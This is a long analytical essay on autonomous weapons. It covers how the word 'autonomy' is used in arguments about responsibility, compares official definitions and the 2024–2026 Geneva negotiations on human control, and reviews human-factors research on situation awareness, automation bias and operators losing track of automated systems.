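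This reply is coherent, since a navy can hold a captain responsible for a ship that runs aground while the captain is asleep without implying that the captain was steering. But the navy appointed the captain before the ship sailed. Armed forces would likewise have to appoint someone in advance for each automated attack, and Weber and Suchman's theory provides no basis for choosing that person.

### One word in two senses

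The following argument appears valid:

1. The weapon is autonomous.
2. Autonomous agents answer for their acts.
3. So the weapon answers for its acts.

It fails because "autonomous" changes its meaning between the premises.

| Sense of "autonomous" | "The weapon is autonomous" | "Autonomous agents answer for their acts" |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering: selects and attacks targets without further human action | True of any autonomous weapon system | False, since a Phalanx gun does this and cannot answer for anything |
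| Philosophical: governs itself by reasons or values of its own | Unsupported for any weapon in service | Plausible, though an autonomous agent may do wrong without being to blame |

The claim about the weapon depends on the engineering sense of autonomy and the claim about agents depends on the philosophical one, so neither sense gives good grounds for both claims.

The same shift in meaning can also lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that every weapon remains under human control, because only autonomous agents escape that control and no machine is truly autonomous. Sharkey and Suchman hold that a robot lacks moral agency and so cannot be held accountable. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a person is controlling the robot.

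People seldom state either argument in full, but the usual vocabulary encourages both. The Pentagon's roadmap for 2011 to 2036 called autonomous systems "self-directed toward a goal" and "governed by laws and strategies that direct their behavior". This sounds almost Kantian, except that people wrote the laws for the systems. At a trade fair in Tel Aviv in 2014, Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries described an attack drone that "thinks and decides for itself", in a report quoted by Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*. Suchman objects to this use of "decide" because the word normally implies deliberation, whereas the machine applies a specification for recognising targets.

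The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such terms "wishful mnemonics", names for what researchers hope a program does. He suggested giving the program a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether the claim about it is still as easy to defend. If we replace "autonomous" with G0034, the first premise means only that the weapon has property G0034, and anyone who wants to hold the weapon responsible has to show that things with this property are responsible for what they do.

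Reserving "autonomy" for Kant's sense would not be a good solution. Gransche (2024) observes in *Normgiving Technology* that someone could always correct the supposedly proper use by citing an older one, such as the political autonomy Herodotus described. Writers need only make clear which sense they mean.

### When a decision is the operator's own

Machines can also affect the autonomy of the people who use them. Opinio Juris' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework* (2024) raises the possibility that working with AI will fundamentally change the quality of people's ability to make choices and act in war. But people do not lose their autonomy merely by taking advice, because they still act on their own judgement that they should follow it. Patients do this when they agree to an operation they could not have planned themselves.

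Suppose an officer approves a building as a target from a list ranked by software. On Frankfurt's account, the approval is the officer's own if the officer wholeheartedly wants to be guided by the ranking. This test is weak, since the officer may be content with the software only because everyone else in the room is. Dworkin's condition would also require that nobody has manipulated the officer into being content, for instance by designing a screen that hides the system's past mistakes.

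A better test is whether the officer responds to reasons, and so would have refused if the case for the attack had been worse. This doesn't require the officer to recheck every intercepted message. An officer who knows that the software often mistakes farm vehicles for launchers at dusk, and asks for another look at those cases, is responding to a reason to doubt the software. An officer who would have approved whatever was at the top of the list is in much the same position as the president who approves the army's laws.

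The officer must also be able to refuse in practice. If every refusal brings a reprimand and approvals pass without comment, the officer has formal authority to refuse but little power to use it. Benson and Westlund's emphasis on justification suggests also checking whether the officer could defend the approval to a critic. "The software gave it 92 per cent" is a defence only if the officer can explain why such scores deserve trust.

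An officer can meet these conditions for some decisions and not for others. Philosophers give the example of smokers who run the rest of their lives but cannot control their smoking. A decision based on a mistake can still be the officer's own. If the software labels a school as a barracks and the officer has good reason to believe it, the officer still decides to attack, though reasonable ignorance may excuse the officer from blame.

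Speed is harder to reconcile with personal autonomy. Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, recalls Wiener's 1960 warning about using computers as a substitute for human decisions in war, partly because machines and people work on such different time scales. An air-defence crew with two seconds to veto a launch cannot weigh the reasons for it. But Michael Bratman argues that people can also govern themselves through plans. The crew can decide in advance when to switch the battery to automatic, for how long and in which airspace. That decision can be their own if they understand how the battery is likely to behave and can change the plan when conditions change. But having a veto does not make each later launch a separate decision of theirs if they have no time to consider using it.

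## What armed forces and treaty negotiators mean by autonomy

A government that defines autonomous weapons also decides which of its own weapons a rule will cover. Two weapons already in service, the Phalanx missile-defence gun and the radar-hunting Harpy, show how much the official definitions differ. The Harpy is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack.

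### Five definitions and two weapons

The United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a tank selected by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous.

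Both test weapons are autonomous under this definition. The Harpy's crew choose an area and a kind of radar, but the machine finds the particular radar, and the Phalanx selects each missile itself. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, along with supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against missiles and similar threats. It does not forbid either test weapon, but a new Harpy would need the review, while a new Phalanx would be exempt.

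Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits on development. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the update to tighten the existing categories, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

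For years, British doctrine used a much more demanding test, which underlies the third of Kalpouzos's terms. The Ministry of Defence called a system "autonomous" only if it could understand a commander's higher-level intent and choose between courses of action to achieve it. Neither the Harpy nor the Phalanx comes close to meeting this test. The Harpy compares signals with a list and has no representation of why anyone wants the radar destroyed. No other weapon in service met the test either, so British ministers could promise not to build autonomous weapons without giving up any existing weapon. A House of Lords committee criticised the definition in 2018 for differing from those of most other governments. By 2022 the ministry instead referred to weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

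NATO's glossary describes an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to reach desired goals, within set parameters, using acquired knowledge and a developing awareness of the situation. The definition allows for an unpredictable course of action. Whether a Harpy qualifies depends on whether matching a signal to a list counts as deciding, and readers could answer that differently. Allies who disagree about particular weapons can all accept wording like this, but a lawyer couldn't use it to determine which of those weapons are autonomous.

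The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomy only by the critical functions of selecting a target and applying force to it. Any weapon that performs both without human intervention counts as autonomous, however simple it is. The Harpy and the Phalanx qualify, and the Red Cross regards mines as rudimentary examples. The definition can be this broad because the Red Cross doesn't propose to ban every weapon it covers. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others.

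A 2022 Chinese working paper proposed prohibiting only systems with five traits, according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. The system must be lethal, allow no human intervention, be impossible to terminate, have indiscriminate effects and evolve beyond anyone's control. A weapon that lacks even one of these traits stays legal as long as people are "appropriately" involved. The Harpy falls outside the ban because it homes in on radars and doesn't learn, although it is lethal and its crew may be unable to recall it. The Phalanx is also excluded because its crew can switch it off. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so China can support this ban with almost no effect on its own programmes.

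| Definition | Harpy | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous, and needs senior review | Autonomous, but exempt from review when supervised and defending a crewed ship |
| Older British doctrine | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| NATO glossary | Depends on what counts as deciding | Depends on what counts as deciding |
| Red Cross | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| China's test for a ban | Outside it | Outside it |

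The Red Cross and China don't disagree about what a Harpy does. The Red Cross defines a wide class of weapons and then argues about which of them to ban, while China writes the conditions for a ban into its definition. Comparing the breadth of two definitions without also comparing the rules attached to them is therefore misleading.

### The Geneva definition

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked through successive drafts under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

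The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covers any integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Both test weapons, the Harpy and the Phalanx, fit this description. A system still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets, so a Harpy's owners can't argue that it is exempt because they loaded the list of signals it attacks. It also counts if its owners can use it solely to destroy objects, so a navy can't argue that a Phalanx is exempt because it fires only at missiles. But the draft allows "certain types of systems" to be excluded later, and a navy might hope to exempt its guns that way.

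The definition changed again before the group finished its work. On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, in den Bosch explained how to read the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, he said the test was now what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them. The capability test has an odd result for weapons with two modes. Blanchard and Bruun would classify a Patriot battery by how its crew is using it. Under the capability test, a Patriot in manual mode would seem to count as a lethal autonomous weapon even while an operator approves every shot, because it is still capable of firing by itself.

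In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that makes its own choice from a class of targets still falls within the definition, so a Harpy that can attack any hostile radar in a valley is covered. A missile that can attack only the vehicles its crew has picked out seems to fall outside it, and American policy would call that missile semi-autonomous.

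### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

The negotiators argued harder over what role people must have in using such weapons. American policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other states started from meaningful human control. Definitions of this standard vary, but it requires humans to control the use of force in substance and not only in form.

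"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that a system defending against drones under heavy threat may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a city. A captain who checks the airspace and then switches a Phalanx to automatic could satisfy the American standard without approving any individual shot. Supporters of meaningful human control mostly agree that the right amount of control varies with the circumstances. But unlike "appropriate", which can allow very little human judgment, "meaningful" sets a minimum level of control, although nobody has agreed how to measure that minimum.

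American officials object that any fixed threshold would be arbitrary across so many weapons and missions, and would hamper their forces against enemies who ignored it. They also say the existing law of armed conflict already requires human judgment where it matters. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan's delegate later pointed out that care, unlike capacity, is a standard of conduct rather than an ability to act. A commander who had been careful would therefore have met the standard whatever the weapon was able to do.

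In June 2026 a Senate committee tried to define the American phrase in the annual defence bill, which was still before Congress in early December.

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which was already a compromise. Belgium recalled in the September debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that it and many others had first asked for meaningful human control. Under the draft, this meant that states should keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command, make sure they can deactivate them in time, and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A commander launching a salvo of Harpys would have to decide which radars they may attack, how many, for how many hours and over what area.

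In den Bosch then proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this because the old order could suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human control is only one of the controls a force needs, which also include restrictions built into the weapon. Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked for "human" to apply to both words. Greece also preferred the original wording, but accepted the change because the next sentence stated that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly". That sentence resolves Pakistan's objection about grammar, but not Sri Lanka's complaint that "indirectly" could reduce control to programming the weapon before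 the mission.

Ireland tried to prevent that by proposing that people be required to keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that a person defending against missiles that arrive within seconds has no time to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway, which supported Ireland, denied that the wording required constant control. It read the proposal to mean that if the law calls for a judgment at a certain moment, someone must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that moment.

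Norway's reading largely resolves the air-defence example. Nobody can assess each missile that a Phalanx fires at, but the captain can switch the gun off when a helicopter is due to land. A Harpy that can't be recalled is much harder to reconcile with that reading. If an ambulance stops beside the radar after launch, the crew may see it through a drone's camera and still be unable to do anything. The Red Cross maintained that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but it did not ask for direct control over the weapon itself. It wanted limits on targets, time and area in every case. It also wanted autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a building that is a military target only through its use may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.

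States disagreed about whether such limits were compulsory. Israel wanted the text to say that measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. The American delegation regarded three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It found one draft clause too weak because the clause required only that people be able to limit a weapon's effects, when the law requires them to do so. But it thought that intervening in a weapon's operation, or deactivating it, would sometimes not be feasible.

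The draft allowed a weapon to change its mission substantially if "a human" authorised the change. Belgium pointed out that this human might be an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted the text to specify someone operating the system.

### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September. The reversed phrase seems to have survived, since Türkiye's delegate referred that day to "control and human judgment" throughout the text. The following week, In den Bosch's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* also described a requirement of control and human judgment, tied to compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict.

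A good deal had been cut from the text by then. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the cuts to certain states, including Russia and the United States. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In den Bosch emphasised what remained, including a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. This requirement is weaker than explainability, because an operator may know that a weapon attacks radars within ten kilometres but be unable to find out why it selected a particular one.

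The December draft also contained a clause on automation bias, which is over-reliance on machine output, shown by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Under the clause, states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate this bias "as much as possible". It listed no measures, although other parts of the draft recommended training and understandable interfaces. The clause probably survived into the final version. In the last week of talks, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the text's references to preventing and mitigating bias, and it did not mention them in its later account of what the final version lost. This is not certain, because those references could have been to the draft's separate clause on bias in data, and the group was still changing the text on its last day.

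### Why advisory software escapes

Even if the clause survived, it would apply only to lethal autonomous weapons. Operators of these weapons can over-rely on them, for instance by trusting a system's report that an area contains no civilian radars. But a person who approves recommended targets one by one from a list has far more occasions to follow a bad recommendation, and the Geneva text doesn't cover the software that recommends the targets.

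Suppose a program ranks two hundred buildings, an officer approves each after a short look, and aircraft then bomb them. Under the American directive, the bombs are at most semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the targets. The Red Cross and Geneva definitions exclude this arrangement because a human intervenes between selection and attack, and China's test for a ban excludes it because the officer could have refused. Each definition depends on whether a person intervenes, regardless of how carefully they do it. The Geneva definition includes weapons and other technology in "functionally integrated" combination, which might cover target-list software connected directly to a drone. If the developer then added a button for a human to press before each attack, the system would probably fall outside the definition again.

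One reason for limiting the scope to weapons is that the convention exists to regulate them. Another is that the program that ranks buildings may also sort intelligence reports that never lead to an attack. CSIS nevertheless proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would cover the program, but officials would then have to decide whether a map server or a translation tool was also part of the weapon.

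*Human Responsibility Retained* cites reports that Israeli officers spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, and argues that under such a workload the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" can become nominal oversight. The warning is reasonable, but under the usual definitions Lavender is decision-support software, not an autonomous weapon, so a stricter rule for autonomous weapons would not have changed how those officers worked.

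### A treaty or something less

Russia, Türkiye and the United States accepted the September report but opposed how other states hoped to use it. Russia told a preparatory meeting that the law of armed conflict already applies in full, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It also called human control important, but wanted each state to choose what form that control would take.

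Türkiye's reservations were the most detailed. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It read each "must" as referring to duties a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many detailed rules on attacks, so this reading leaves it with fewer duties than most European states. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

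Austria argued that the agreed elements should now become the basis for negotiating an instrument, and that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch reported that by September 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher count in November. Jurist, a legal news service, describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. China supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", but it abstained in a 2025 UN General Assembly vote on completing the elements of an instrument. Russia and the United States voted against.

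Before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, a group of seven countries asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from Peru's ambassador, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. On 21 November the conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, but it did not agree to negotiate a treaty and left open whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Once the experts have finished drafting, they are to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the states that opposed a treaty mandate in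 November will be able to block a protocol then too.

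## How automation changes what operators know about a situation

Most official definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a person can intervene, but people can't tell when to intervene if they don't know what is happening. Researchers call knowing what is happening "situation awareness". Much of what they know about it comes from cockpits and industrial control rooms, where people supervised automatic systems long before anyone used machine learning to find targets.

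### Three levels of awareness

In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Mica Endsley follows a 1988 definition that divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next.

An air-defence operator can fail at perception, comprehension or projection. Suppose an airliner with a sick passenger leaves its usual route and descends towards a nearby airfield. An operator who is busy with a radio call may not see the altitude change on the screen, which is a failure of perception. An operator who sees the descent but takes it for an attack has failed at comprehension. A third operator fails at projection by recognising a diverted airliner but not foreseeing that in two minutes it will enter a zone where the battery, now in automatic mode, fires at anything descending fast. A brighter symbol on the screen might help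 the first operator but would not help the other two. Real crews have shot down aircraft they misjudged, as the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes did in 1988 and Patriot crews did in 2003.

Lawful attacks depend on this kind of knowledge. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, argues that the law of armed conflict presupposes it, because no rule can specify in advance how to recognise a civilian in every situation. Suchman uses a military definition of situational awareness that also covers political, cultural and economic conditions, so an operator who knows the position of every aircraft on the screen may still lack it if, for example, they don't know that refugees are leaving from the airfield.

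### Measuring what operators know

Operators can't report what they have missed, so asking them how well they understand a situation can give misleading answers. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers instead freeze a simulation, hide the displays and ask operators questions that have definite answers. They then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

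*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes a typical use. The experimenters stopped a flight simulation at six points, for up to five minutes each time, and asked 38 questions covering all three levels. Participants had to turn away from the flight displays to write their answers, and their score was the number they got right. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* applied the method to army staff in a training exercise, where a questionnaire appeared on their screens twice a day.

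*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, cites an analysis of 152 studies in which the method detected a predicted difference in awareness 85.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used the method as intended. These results are good evidence that the method responds to changes in automation or expertise, but weaker evidence that it measures awareness itself, because a test of memory or general alertness might respond to many of the same changes.

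The method is also hard to use outside a simulator, because researchers cannot freeze a battle and whoever writes the questions needs to know roughly what will happen. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes an alternative, questioning operators while they work, but this gives them another task. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tested whether recordings of brain activity could replace the questions, using electrical signals from 29 people and a light-based measure from 24.

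*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* reports the complaint that researchers decide beforehand what situation awareness consists of and then score people against that idea. Some researchers also doubt that awareness builds up from perception to projection, because what people expect affects where they look. For example, an operator who expects an attack will look for signs of one.

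Other critics think "loss of situation awareness" explains very little. Endsley's slides list it as a major cause of 88 per cent of the airline accidents involving human error between 1989 and 1992. But an investigator who knows how a flight ended can nearly always find something the crew didn't know. Saying that the crew lost awareness may only restate this, and it can shift blame from a confusing machine to the people using it.

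A further objection is that awareness can belong to a whole team and its equipment. The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example could not see the compound, but analysts had studied it. A questionnaire given only to the pilot would understate the knowledge behind the strike.

The concept of situation awareness still has uses. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 87 studies, found that people with better awareness tended to perform better, though the association was only moderate. The freeze method is a reasonable way to compare two designs in the same simulator with the same questions, but the label "situation awareness" is a poor basis for deciding whether an operator was at fault.

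### How operators lose track

Operators who monitor an automated task tend to lose awareness of it, and eventually the skill to do it themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

People learn less from watching than from doing. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial control, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) points out that people running a plant by hand remember its current readings and also their own earlier predictions and decisions, which help them choose their next action. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer doesn't have time to build it up.

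In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists, and varied how much control the people kept. Lower awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the expert system failed, and the amount of control people had kept affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this loss was most likely caused by the change from active to passive processing of information.

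People are also bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites research by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. This applies better to a radar crew on a quiet night than to one under constant attack. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

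Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an airliner that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps correctly, and the warning system they relied on to catch this gave no warning. Relying on the absence of a warning in this way is one form of automation bias.

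Automation can also remove the signs that something is going wrong. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The pilot didn't realise because the autopilot kept correcting for the imbalance until it no longer could. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. If the pilot had been steering, the growing effort of keeping the aircraft straight would have been a warning. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously. Target-recognition software can have the same fault as the autopilot if it shows an operator the word "launcher" but not how blurred the picture was.

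Many machines have several modes, and operators can be wrong about which one is active. On the Airbus A320, the same control can set either the angle or the rate of descent. Endsley's slides describe a possible mode error in 1992, in which an A320 crew set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant 3.3 degrees. At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed, a 3.3-degree path is a descent of only about 800 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have been descending about four times as fast as intended. An air-defence crew could make an equally serious mistake if they thought their battery was in manual mode when it was in automatic. They might take their time identifying an aircraft because they believed nothing would fire without them.

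The last cause develops over months or years. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots the target and then overcorrects. Experienced operators who only monitor the plant can end up controlling it like novices, and may struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a plant fault or from their own clumsy correction.

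Operators also forget how to diagnose problems if they rarely have to do it. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. The same could happen to image analysts. An officer who spent ten years finding vehicles in aerial photographs knows what a decoy looks like, but a successor who has only checked a computer's labels may not.

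### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's central argument is that automation can make the human contribution more important and harder to provide. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Operators get little practice at them because the machine does the routine work. When operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal.

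In an air-defence battery, for example, the computer might deal with missiles that fly fast on a predictable path, leaving the crew to judge a slow aircraft with a broken transponder or a drone that resembles a friendly one. Crews might once have learned to judge such cases by identifying hundreds of ordinary aircraft, but the computer now identifies those.

A second irony of supervision is that an organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people, and then asks a person to check them. If the computer considers more information than the person can follow, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" if the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough. Making the computer work at a pace and by methods that people can follow would help, but it might lose the advantage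 that justified installing it.

Checking everything can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer help worsened overall performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer only added to their work. An officer who examines every building on a target list as thoroughly as if the list did not exist would be in a similar position.

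As a remedy, Bainbridge recommends regular practice at manual control, on a simulator if necessary. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. Another irony is that the automated systems that least often need human help may require the most training. Written procedures don't remove the need for training, because they can't cover everything and operators have to fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the whole profession, arguing that engineers treat variation in human performance as a problem to control, although their procedures and automation would rarely work without it.

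Bainbridge was making an argument from industrial experience, and it left open how large these effects are. Later experiments tried to measure them.

### The trade-off in experiments

Kaber and Endsley had thirty students play a simple game in which coloured boxes of various sizes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for boxes that reached the centre. The experimenters tested ten ways of dividing the work with a computer, from fully manual to fully automatic. In some trials, the automation failed three times and left the students in manual control for a minute. The experimenters paused other trials three times to ask the students about the boxes.

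*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment in which students had to deal with boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. More boxes reached the centre under manual control than at any other level of automation. The students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer carried out their plans. Handing over that part of the work helped only while the automation was working, and it made recovery worse after a failure.

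One small experiment can't establish a general pattern. The broadest attempt to find one is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss in an exchange with Kaber about levels of automation. The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A greater degree meant that the machine did more of a given function or took over later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

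The original articles rarely reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, it ranked the designs by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means more automation always went with a higher result, −1 means it always went with a lower one, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

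| Result | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and worsen recovery. The routine benefit is the firmest finding. The evidence on awareness is much more mixed. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no relationship in four and rose in two. The scores measure the consistency of an effect, so they can't show whether a recovery took one second longer or thirty.

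The meta-analysis also suggested that the harm increases sharply when a machine goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared designs on both sides of this boundary, the score for recovery was −0.90. But according to the individual results, only two of the six measured recovery, and both came from the same researchers as the meta-analysis. The boundary is plausible, since people probably remember a situation better if they have had to choose what to do about it, but two experiments are not enough to establish it as a rule for designing weapons.

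One of those two is somewhat relevant to the military because it tested people at night after more than 20 hours awake. They performed better with more automation and were more careful about trusting it than when rested, but they were also at greater risk of doing badly when it failed. A tired crew might therefore benefit most from automation and have the most trouble without it.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think are different in kind from simple ones. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. A professional crew should recover better than a student who has just learned the task, but might also face several faults at once.

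Whether the trade-off is worth accepting depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew handles 90 per cent of cases correctly by hand, 97 per cent when the automation works, and 40 per cent when it fails. If the failure rate is *p*, the crew's overall success rate with automation is 0.97(1 − *p*) + 0.40*p*. With failures in 2 per cent of cases, the success rate is about 96 per cent, and automation is clearly better. The advantage disappears when failures reach about 12 per cent. A factory can estimate its failure rate from past records, but an enemy will try to raise a weapon's failure rate by jamming it or using decoys. Those attempts may also come together, when the crew has least time to recover.

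*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which making a system more autonomous and reliable leaves its operators less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they must.

### From autopilots to current AI

These experiments tested expert systems, simulated control tasks and other fairly narrow kinds of automation. They don't show how much awareness people lose when they work with a large language model, but most of the causes of that loss could apply there too. Staff officers who read a model's summary of fifty intelligence reports, instead of writing their own, don't have to decide which reports matter and which contradict each other. They may not know that two of the reports disagreed, and after a few years they may also be worse at writing summaries themselves.

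Language models can analyze a situation and recommend an action in the same answer, so if there is a real boundary between analysis and choice, it is easy to cross by accident. A planner who asks only what is happening in a valley may also get a suggested course of action, and will then have that suggestion in mind before considering alternatives.

More recent evidence from road vehicles is inconsistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found drivers glanced away from the road much more often when the car was partly driving itself. Some also found that drivers' mental workload became unsuitable for the task, while others found it similar to that of manual driving.

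### When automation improves awareness

Armed forces often buy automation to improve awareness. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons*, a 2015 plan for autonomous systems, promised tools that would enhance airmen's situation awareness while leaving them in charge. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) similarly argues that if AI handles technical details, people could spend more time on larger questions, including whether an attack is lawful.

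Endsley and Kaber found that people had better awareness and a lower workload when the computer selected among the options, which conflicts with the idea that choosing for oneself always helps. Their students may have had more to do than they could manage, so taking away one decision left them more time to look at the screen. Software that removes the obvious airliners might similarly help a radar operator facing forty tracks, though an operator with two tracks would gain very little.

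The benefit also depends on what people do with the time they save. If software halves the work of checking a target and the officer uses the saved time to study who lives nearby, awareness should improve. But if a commander responds by doubling the number of targets, the officer has no extra time to study each one and loses the knowledge that came from doing the work the software took over.

People should sometimes stay out of the loop, because automation can be safer than even expert control. Kahn describes how F/A-18 pilots on American aircraft carriers keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. The flight manual tells them to "remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely.

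But a catapult launch is unusually favourable to automation. It lasts a few seconds, so vigilance has no time to decline, and nobody is trying to deceive the flight computer. The pilot takes over straight afterwards and so stays in practice. A crew supervising an automatic air-defence battery may wait weeks for an attack that the enemy has designed to confuse the system.

Bainbridge's advice for such cases depends on how quickly a failure does harm. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can reasonably take over by hand. With less time, they may be able to delay the harm with a response they practise often on a realistic simulator. If the failure does harm within seconds, people can't help, and the automatic response has to be reliable. Where engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that they should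 not build the system.

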